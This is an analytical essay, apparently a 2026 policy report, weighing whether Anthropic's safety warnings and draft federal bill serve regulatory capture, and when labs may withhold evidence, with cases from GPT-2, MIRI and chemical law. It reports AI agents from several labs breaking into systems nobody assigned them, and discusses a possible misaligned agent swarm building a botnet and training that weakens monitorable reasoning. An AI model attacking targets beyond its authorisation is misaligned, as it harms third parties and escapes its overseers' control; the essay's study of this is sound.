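The premise that warnings serve as advertising fits some warnings better than others. If a company says that its model can find flaws in almost any software, programmers will infer that it is good at code. But many businesses would hesitate to buy from a company that admits its agents attacked targets nobody gave them. Sacks himself wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. If he is right, admitting to loss of control would be poor advertising. Investors may still prefer the company that seems most careful. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "the market will reward" safe AI.

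Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies, but the framework that Anthropic published in June would exempt them. It would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If audits cost $20 million a year, they would ruin a start-up with revenue of $10 million, but the start-up would not be subject to them. A company just over the revenue threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on audits. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, based on annualized third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, the figure given in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Such rules could still slow the challenger most likely to catch the leaders, but they would not strangle new companies "in the cradle", as The American Conservative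 warns they would.

In October 2025, Amodei defended Anthropic by arguing that damaging start-ups made no sense for a company that sells to tens of thousands of them, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. This answers only part of the charge, because Anthropic loses when start-ups build a cheaper substitute for Claude.

The premise about open-weight models is stronger. Townhall names Meta, which has released open models, as the competitor most exposed to Anthropic's plans. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so audit fees are unlikely to be a problem for it. Rules that require lasting safeguards would be, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this adds no capability but lets the model answer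 requests it previously refused. A sincere regulator might therefore be stricter with open models, which would benefit laboratories with closed models. Those laboratories have a strong interest in that outcome because their lead is small. A Mozilla report in September put the best open-weight models only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

Such rules could also make people less safe. The American Conservative reports that when Hugging Face tried to use Claude to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, Claude's guardrails blocked the work, so the company used an open model called GLM instead.

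### Which of Amodei's facts outsiders can check

The fourth premise, that outsiders cannot check the evidence, is only partly true of Amodei's two essays. Public evidence is strongest for the incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed break-ins from May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Outsiders can be confident that such incidents happen, but they don't know how often.

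Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development also has some outside support. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed AI's help was much of the reason. Other outsiders cannot repeat the estimate without the same data.

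The forecast about the internet is much harder to check. Amodei imagines a swarm as misaligned as the agents in the Hugging Face attack but more capable. He thinks it could build a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not say which abilities the agents lack today or how he arrived at his estimate of six to 12 months. That period ends in September 2027, but he forecast only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he would not be proved wrong if no such attack happened by then. Outsiders would learn more from a test on a simulated network.

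*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, adds claims about Anthropic's conduct. The table sorts the main factual claims in both essays.

| Claim | What outsiders can see | What only the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have attacked systems that nobody told them to attack | Hugging Face's detection of one attack; disclosures by four companies | The complete logs, and any cases not yet disclosed |
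| AI is speeding up AI development | METR's estimate | The data behind it |
| A swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months | Past attacks and the general trend in released models | Results from unreleased models |
| An extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk | Published safety research | Most of the work in progress |
| AI may soon be able to build its successor with no human involvement | Some company measurements | The models and most of their results |
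| Anthropic has given up revenue for safety | Release dates and usage restrictions | How much money it lost |

Public evidence shows that there is a problem. To assess how urgent it is and how much a slowdown would help, readers rely much more on Amodei's judgement of things they can't see. A legislator who accepts the public evidence may also adopt the timetable and the remedy. A company could use information in this way to capture a regulator without saying anything false.

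### What Anthropic says it has given up

Some of Anthropic's warnings are much older than its commercial success. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, before the company existed. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale", and he recommended testing and audits. That July, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic as a start-up ceding control of its board to experts with only a limited financial stake in its success. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at only $1.4 billion in March 2025. So Amodei did not invent his concerns to sell shares in 2026. But sincere beliefs can become commercially convenient, and the regulation he wanted before Anthropic had a lead might now protect that lead.

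In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, listed nine things Anthropic had done that were hard to reconcile with its warnings. thezvi reproduced the list and much of Amodei's reply. Calvin's items included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also cited a draft bill, discussed below, and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on misconfigured tests, a claim Anthropic later walked back.

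Amodei answered that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. Then he gave his own list of choices that had cost the company money:

- Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular.
- It uses biological-weapon filters so strict that they block legitimate scientists, and rivals advertise their looser ones.
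- It had its Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".
- It does not sell to companies under Chinese control, and it supports limits on chip exports to China.

He also mentioned "the events of February 2026", without describing them. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that month because the company would not allow some offensive military uses of its models. Anthropic risked a great deal in that dispute for no obvious commercial gain. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for a principle, but it has little bearing on whether AI will soon build its own successors.

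The other items are more mixed. Restrictions on China also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The filters have a downside that biologists notice every day, although Anthropic had left them off for its contractors for eleven months. thezvi accepted that the listed choices were expensive but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei believes his list far outweighs Calvin's. Outsiders can't compare the two lists because the size of each sacrifice is unpublished.

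A costly act shows that a company sincerely cares about safety only if a cynical company would not find the act worthwhile. Suppose a company gains *B* in reputation, investment or favourable rules from an act that costs *C*. A cynical company will act if *C* is less than *B*. A sincere company also places some value, *V*, on safety itself, so it will act if *C* is less than *B + V*. The act therefore distinguishes them only if *C* is between *B* and *B + V*.

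The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is hard to place in that range. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of employees to security and safety work and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

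Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, so the delay was not really news. The author accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the flotation. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models, and outsiders can at least observe that pause.

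The share price does not show what the delay cost either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay.

### What the flotation changed

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At that value, a statement that moves the share price by 1% changes shareholders' wealth by about $13 billion. Amodei's warnings already reached customers and officials, and now they also reach traders who act on them within minutes.

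This gives Anthropic more reason to look careful and much more reason not to slow down. Wang and Soni, who saw a version of the prospectus in September, report that Anthropic told investors its revenue depended on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi's harsher reading of the public filing is that the core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to rivals if it failed at this. In September Amodei had said publicly that the same process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company can honestly think something is dangerous and commercially unavoidable, but it will be under great pressure to decide that it has been careful enough.

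The prospectus also contains evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic listed "sweeping regulatory responses" to an AI accident among the threats to its business. Newsbeast reports that the company also warned that its public positions on safety might bring investigations and selective enforcement. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so the 93 pages of risks show little about anyone's sincerity. But a company that expected its warnings to produce only friendly regulation would have had fewer regulatory risks to list.

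Critics also misjudge Anthropic's finances. The American Conservative suggests that unprofitable laboratories want a slowdown so that they can spend less without being overtaken. That may describe OpenAI, whose losses were still growing. thezvi found that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand, so it did not need such a slowdown to stay solvent. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, which would be a burden if progress slowed.

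### The leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and accept regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even then the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act alone. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

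Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explained why a stop order would be hard to get. The government would have to show how and when the model could cause a catastrophe and prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge would give the government's view no special weight. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again. Wiblin doubted that a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would count as imminent. The draft also listed halting a dangerous model among the powers that states would lose. Because of an apparent drafting error, that clause was not connected to the part that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep the power.

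thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes Calvin's view that the bill would protect people less than existing law does. Alex Bores, a New York politician, pointed out that the bill fell short of Anthropic's own June framework, in which the company said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

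Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other laboratories had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill. He also suggested an innocent reason for keeping the bill's emergency powers weak, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse such powers. Anthropic had reason to fear this. It lost its Pentagon contracts in February and had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*.

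Wiblin accepts that reason but shows that it explains little. If Anthropic distrusted President Trump, it could have left the states their powers or let state attorneys general ask the federal court for a stop order, but the draft did neither. Some desire to override state laws was normal in Washington at the time. An earlier House draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even so, distrust of Trump cannot explain why California should lose the power to require safety disclosures.

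The leak supports a different accusation from the one Sacks made in August. He predicted a slow approval system that would keep competitors out. The draft would have given the government very little power to do that. Its main benefit to Anthropic would have been protection from stricter rules, which still fits Stigler's broad description of regulation that works for the industry. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who welcomed Amodei's September appeal, had raised a similar concern in The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, writing that his proposals might be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation.

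Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the parts of the bill that override state law, but Wiblin notes that the promised changes would not let states halt a model. Amodei went further in his November essay. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas and should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. Sacks asked on X whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for".

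### From a motive to a verdict

The four premises, if true, would show that Anthropic could profit from false warnings and that outsiders might not catch them, but not that the warnings are false. A commercial motive is a reason to trust a company's claims less, as the previous section's figures illustrated, but the break-ins at Hugging Face happened regardless of Amodei's motives for writing about them.

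The accusers have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, Huang sells chips to most of the industry, and LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away. Brivael Le Pogam, who called Amodei's November plan "Skynet with a press office" (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026), co-founded an AI start-up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which is itself on one side of the AI race, accused Washington of seeking "regulatory monopolies". On the other side of the debate, the investor Reid Hoffman held a stake in Anthropic when he defended it. Dismissing everyone with an interest would leave few people to listen to. Von Thun's remark that the laboratories' fears are mostly genuine deserves more attention than most, because his institute exists to fight corporate power.

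Some of the critics' objections are also fair regardless of anyone's motives. Le Pogam, for example, objects to Amodei's plan because Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could switch it off.

A company that sincerely fears AI may still design a law to suit itself, so its commercial motives matter more when judging the law it proposes than when judging its claim that a danger exists. The case for the law is also easier to check, because anyone can read a bill and see whom it would exempt, who could enforce it and which laws it would override, without access to an unreleased model. A legislator could accept Amodei's claims about the agents and still reject Anthropic's draft.

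Sacks's best argument follows this line. He told Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "I don't see what you see in the lab." He said that if their unreleased models really frightened them, he supported their slowing down, and they needed nobody's permission. But a laboratory that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, so a sincere laboratory would want its rivals to slow down too, as would a cartel. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that in September Anthropic had committed to admitting outside evaluators but not to slowing down alone, a choice that both explanations predict.

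Conduct is better evidence when the two explanations predict different behavior. A company seeking protection would ask for less in private than it demands in public, and the October draft appears to fit that pattern. Such a company would also prefer audits to liability. Townhall used this as a test in September, noting that Amodei's first essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its models did more harm. Amodei has now endorsed liability in writing, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic's lobbyists defend it when Congress offers to limit it.

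Promises that Anthropic can revise by itself count for less. In 2023 it promised to define its next level of safeguards before it reached the current one. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully doing so, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated when asked about this for Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The new waiting period has the same weakness. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on future ones, but it exempts safety work and decides what counts as safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. If Anthropic supported a bill with that waiting period, a regulator it could not choose, and a right for states to set stricter rules, it would be accepting limits that a company looking only for protection would have good reason to oppose.

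## Public danger and trade secrecy as reasons to withhold evidence

A laboratory that claims to have good reason not to publish its evidence (premise 4) usually means that publication would endanger the public, expose commercial secrets, or both. These reasons concern different readers, so the laboratory may have good reason to hide a passage from one group but not from another.

### Two kinds of secret

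Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The clearest examples are specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous. Once physicists know that someone has built a fission bomb, they know that it can be done. Even drawing attention to published facts can help attackers, who would otherwise have to search through many possible ways of doing harm.

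Bostrom's list of information hazards includes the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property and the risk that embarrassing facts will damage a reputation. A company could therefore call the risk of its own embarrassment an information hazard without misusing his term. But in arguments about AI the phrase normally means a danger to the public, and a company that uses it to justify secrecy should use it in that sense.

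American law defines trade secrets more narrowly. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court if somebody misappropriates it. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information, provided that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it has economic value because others do not know it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, specifies that these others are people who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. The act does not stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently. It also protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

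Public danger and trade secrecy justify withholding information from different people. A laboratory should keep hazardous details from everyone who might misuse them, which rules out publication because nobody can vet the readers. A detail that is only a trade secret should also stay unpublished, because competitors could read it, but trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator or an auditor who sells no models and has promised confidentiality.

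Neither public danger nor trade secrecy normally justifies hiding a test's conclusion, the fact that the test took place, or reviewers' disagreement about the result. A recipe for a weapon is dangerous, but reporting that a model gave testers a usable one does not tell anyone how to make the weapon. A 2026 opinion piece in Financial Express proposes that when a security expert removes dangerous details from an evaluator's report, the record should still show the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for the redactions and any material disagreement.

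Bostrom's point about ideas is a good objection to this rule, because sometimes the conclusion itself is dangerous. An announcement that a model has found a cheap new route to a nerve agent could send other people looking for it. The laboratory can usually avoid this by being less specific. If it says only that the model crossed its threshold for chemical weapons, legislators learn that there is a problem and a terrorist learns little. If even that would reveal too much, the laboratory can tell the government privately.

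Bostrom also mentions a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged members from voicing dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. A laboratory could reasonably keep the minutes of its safety meetings private for this reason, but it could still disclose that its staff disagreed and what they disagreed about.

### A test for mixed cases

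Companies often cite public danger and trade secrecy together. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", released in March 2023, cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. Readers could not tell which reason applied to which omission.

To separate public danger from trade secrecy, a laboratory should name, for each item it withholds, a reader who could do harm with it and explain how. It should then remove only what that reader would need, and restore it when the danger has passed. Outsiders can also ask whether the laboratory would have published the item if the news had been good. If so, the laboratory is probably protecting its reputation.

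A working exploit is code that breaks into a particular piece of software. Any criminal could run it, so a laboratory that has one should show it only to people who can help fix the software. It can publish the details once most users have installed the fix. Until then, it can say how many flaws it has found and how serious they are, as Anthropic did with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

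Secrecy about a training method is harder to judge because both reasons apply to the same readers, rival laboratories. A rival could use the method to catch up, and a careless one could use it to build something dangerous. A company might keep the method secret for either reason, so outsiders can't tell from its secrecy which one matters more to it. But an auditor without a computing cluster could do neither of these things, so the laboratory has no good reason to withhold the method from one. The public should also be told about any effects the method has on safety. For example, developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering, and some kinds of training can make that reasoning less reliable. A laboratory can disclose that its method has this effect without explaining how the method works.

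Suppose a model fails a safety test by giving useful help with a pathogen in 30 of 100 attempts. Nobody should publish the prompts and answers, but the failure rate itself contains no biological information. It might tell a terrorist which model to try, so a laboratory that already sells the model has a case for withholding the rate for a few weeks while it repairs the filters. That case is weak if the model is unreleased. Laboratories regularly report in system cards that models have passed such tests, and a laboratory that would publish a score of 0 out of 100 can't plausibly say that a score of 30 is too dangerous to publish.

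Knowing the share of computing power that a laboratory spends on safety would not help an attacker. A rival might learn something about the size of the laboratory's next model from its total computing power, but the percentage does not reveal that total. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised one safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so it evidently did not consider this kind of figure too sensitive. A lawyer might still argue that the figure is a trade secret, since the statute covers financial information. Even if the company may legally keep the figure private, the public could still ask why it wants to. The figure would be imperfect evidence because each company decides what counts as safety work.

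### GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 is the best-known case of a laboratory withholding a language model because of public danger. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and released a much smaller version.

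The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it settled on a staged release, publishing a version with 345 million parameters and sharing the larger ones with selected partners. The February version had been 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and the May version was roughly a quarter. OpenAI released a version about half the full size in August and the complete model in November.

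By August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Its partners had found that people could find GPT-2's output as credible as New York Times articles. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, so its secrecy could have gained only a few months.

OpenAI did fairly well on the test for mixed cases in how it handled the evidence about GPT-2. It said who it feared would misuse the model and how. It withheld what they would need to run or rebuild the model, but published its size, scores, a technical paper and samples of its writing. It also admitted that it had hand-picked the samples and that the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended the decision partly on the grounds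 that faking media had never been so easy. But most outsiders could not measure how much easier GPT-2 would make it, because they did not have the full model.

Critics still use the episode against Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director at the time. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing for Blaze Media (2026), pointed out that GPT-2 now looks primitive and that it "didn't destroy civilization". He argued that people should demand evidence for new predictions because earlier ones failed. OpenAI had never predicted the end of civilisation, and criminals have since used much stronger models for several of the purposes on its list. Even so, the company seems to have overestimated the danger of GPT-2. This counts only slightly against its early judgement, because it expressed its fears tentatively and the precaution had little downside.

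The episode also makes OpenAI's later secrecy look worse. The company held GPT-2 back for nine months and reported what it had learned, but it kept even GPT-4's parameter count secret and gave no date for disclosing it.

### A nonprofit that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful comparison because it had no product to protect. The nonprofit worked on the theory of how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

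MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors in a computer's calculations but does not speed them up. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he argued, it should share them widely. Probability theory alone is not enough to recognise a picture of a cat, but it helped people invent modern machine learning. Soares thought that a good theory of safe AI might similarly help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could predict whether it would.

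He also had practical reasons. Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. If nothing was shared outside MIRI without a decision, they could have the idea first and decide later whether to publish it. MIRI also wanted to avoid spending time explaining half-formed thoughts to people who found them confusing.

Soares expected secrecy to substantially hurt hiring, funding and scientific feedback, but thought the research would still go faster overall. In a comment on Bensinger's (2018) forum post, *On MIRI's new research directions*, Ben Pace called closed-by-default research a very bad strategy for outreach and building a field, though MIRI had said it was no longer attempting either.

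At the end of 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether it failed because the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

Secrecy did not necessarily cause the failure, because ambitious theoretical research often fails when done openly too. But outsiders could not help find out which explanation was right, and other researchers could not learn which approaches to avoid. Outsiders also could not judge the secret work from what MIRI did publish, which the institute described as unrepresentative of its research as a whole. MIRI still received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and did not hold a formal winter fundraiser. Donors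 were paying for work they could not assess, and the main public evidence that it had failed came from the researchers who did it.

Soares's admission is easy to believe because it was against MIRI's interest. The earlier report of steady progress was probably sincere too, but it turned out to be a poor predictor of whether the project would work.

### Whether safety research needs a frontier laboratory

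MIRI had hoped to find foundations for safe AI that did not depend on today's machine learning. Anthropic bet on the opposite approach, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives its argument for working at the frontier:

1. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human-level abilities.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
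3. Researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Therefore an organisation that puts safety first must work with frontier models.

Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. In *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher repeated the case for access to frontier models, warning that the company could lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it botched a training run or missed a breakthrough.

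The four points make a good case that some safety researchers need frontier models. They don't show that those researchers must work for the company that trains and sells the models, or that their findings must stay secret. A laboratory could give outside scientists the same access. Some of the work can also wait for open-weight models, since the best trail the leading closed models by only a few months. But even that delay would matter if a laboratory was already using the stronger model to build its successor.

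The most obvious objection is that another company at the frontier speeds up the race. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023 and said it had begun offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. According to Amodei, the company has since held a lead, so its rivals have to respond. Keeping methods secret only partly limits this effect, because competitors can still see from a successful product what is possible. Bostrom uses the atomic bomb as an example of this kind of hazard.

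Anthropic's defenders reply that others would have built these systems anyway, and that it is better for a cautious company to be among the leaders. A cautious leader can publish safety methods for others to copy, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI, and can show that caution is commercially viable. They may be right, but that depends on what OpenAI, Google and others would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

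Anthropic's assessment of its own benefits is also hard to trust. The company decides which research is too dangerous to publish, how much its safety work helps and whether that help justifies its contribution to the race. If it decided that the help didn't, it would have to give up most of its business. In 2023 it admitted that working on AI might have biased its view of how quickly AI would advance. Bostrom argues that scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, so less prejudiced outsiders should help decide which research to promote. A purely commercial company would also keep its capabilities research secret, so outsiders can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its secrecy.

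The best reply is that outsiders know too little to make these judgements alone, and that Anthropic planned from the start to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. METR has since done some of this work, but when it reviewed the February risk report, it assessed a single risk and not whether the world was safer because Anthropic existed. Anthropic could make that question easier to investigate by listing its most useful safety findings, with the model each one required and whether the experiment also worked on a weaker model that outsiders could have used. Neither public danger nor trade secrecy would justify hiding most of that list.

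### Chemicals, pesticides and medicines

Makers of chemicals, pesticides and drugs also have both trade secrets and evidence about their products' dangers, and legislators have had decades to separate the two. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency must generally protect the trade secrets that companies send it, but this protection does not normally cover health and safety studies of chemicals on the market. The agency can publish a finding that a substance damages the liver while withholding any part of the study that would reveal how the company makes the substance.

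Companies weakened this rule by claiming that the chemical's name was confidential. A reader might then learn that a chemical caused tumours in rats without learning which one. The AI equivalent would be publishing a test result without identifying the model or disclosing whether its safeguards were on. Congress tightened the law in 2016. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and most of these claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

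In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to publish the health and safety data that companies submit when they want to sell a pesticide. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on such data, argued that the government was taking its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property, so the government might owe compensation for revealing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep designated trade secrets confidential. But companies that submitted data after the 1978 change had no such claim, because they knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell their products.

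The court also considered the case where published data reveal a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall. It said that this loss is not the taking of a trade secret, because it arises from customers valuing the product less and not from the company losing an advantage over its competitors. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that fears losing customers if it publishes a failed safety test.

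The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, began publishing companies' clinical trial reports in 2016. It suspended most of this work from 2018 to 2023, after Brexit forced it to leave London. Companies may ask to black out commercially confidential passages, but the agency decides. In the first year, it accepted about a quarter of the commercial redactions they proposed. Drug companies evidently asked for much more secrecy than they could justify, and AI companies might do the same if nobody checked their redactions.

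The Financial Express article illustrates the problem of company-controlled AI audits with an imaginary drug company that pays for a trial, picks the investigators and decides what to publish. Real drug companies also pay for most trials of their products and often choose the investigators. Patients get some protection because regulators see the results and can publish evidence the company would prefer to keep private.

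These precedents support separating AI safety results from the methods used to build models, and having someone other than the company decide which is which. They offer less guidance on how to make a company hand over its evidence. A drug or pesticide maker submits data because it needs permission to sell, but an AI company in the United States needs no such permission to release a new model. That difference could matter in court. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of each cigarette brand public. The lead opinion did not accept permission to keep selling cigarettes as a fair exchange for the companies' secrets. A law that required AI companies to publish safety results but not their training methods would probably be easier to defend.

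Chemical law also largely exempts small quantities used only for research from the advance notice required for a new commercial chemical. That makes sense for a chemical in a laboratory, but an AI model can do harm outside the lab while it is still being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the most capable model involved was on sale. An AI disclosure law with a broad research exemption would therefore miss some of the most important evidence.

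The evidence itself can also be more dangerous. A study of liver damage in rats rarely helps anyone make a better poison, but a complete record of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen might contain usable instructions. Regulators would need experts who can remove those instructions and keep the test result, a skill chemicals regulators seldom need.

They would also have to work faster. The European Medicines Agency publishes trial reports only after the authorities have decided on a drug, but the reports are still useful then because doctors may prescribe the drug for decades. Laboratories replace frontier models within months, so with a similar delay the public might not receive the evidence about a model until its successor was in use.

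## Secret research with results that outsiders can check

People can check some results without knowing how they were obtained. A programmer can confirm a bug with only the software and the steps that make it fail, and a mathematician can check a proof by reading it. A laboratory can therefore keep a model secret and still publish work by the model that outsiders can check. The best-documented attempt involves Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that was too new for METR's spring review.

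### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, in a few weeks. Anthropic said the flaws affected every major operating system and web browser, and that the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. The company gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model instead of releasing it, so that they could repair their software first. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

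*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical evidence. It described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, and left out the details of most others because over 99% were still unpatched. The oldest flaw it described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anyone can check this flaw because OpenBSD's source code and the patch are public.

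Flaws like these are unusually easy to confirm. Many of them make a program write to memory it should not touch, and a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects this. The model also can't have memorised a previously unknown flaw from its training data. This matters because Mythos Preview occasionally relied on its memory of published instructions when the researchers asked it to attack some known flaws in Linux.

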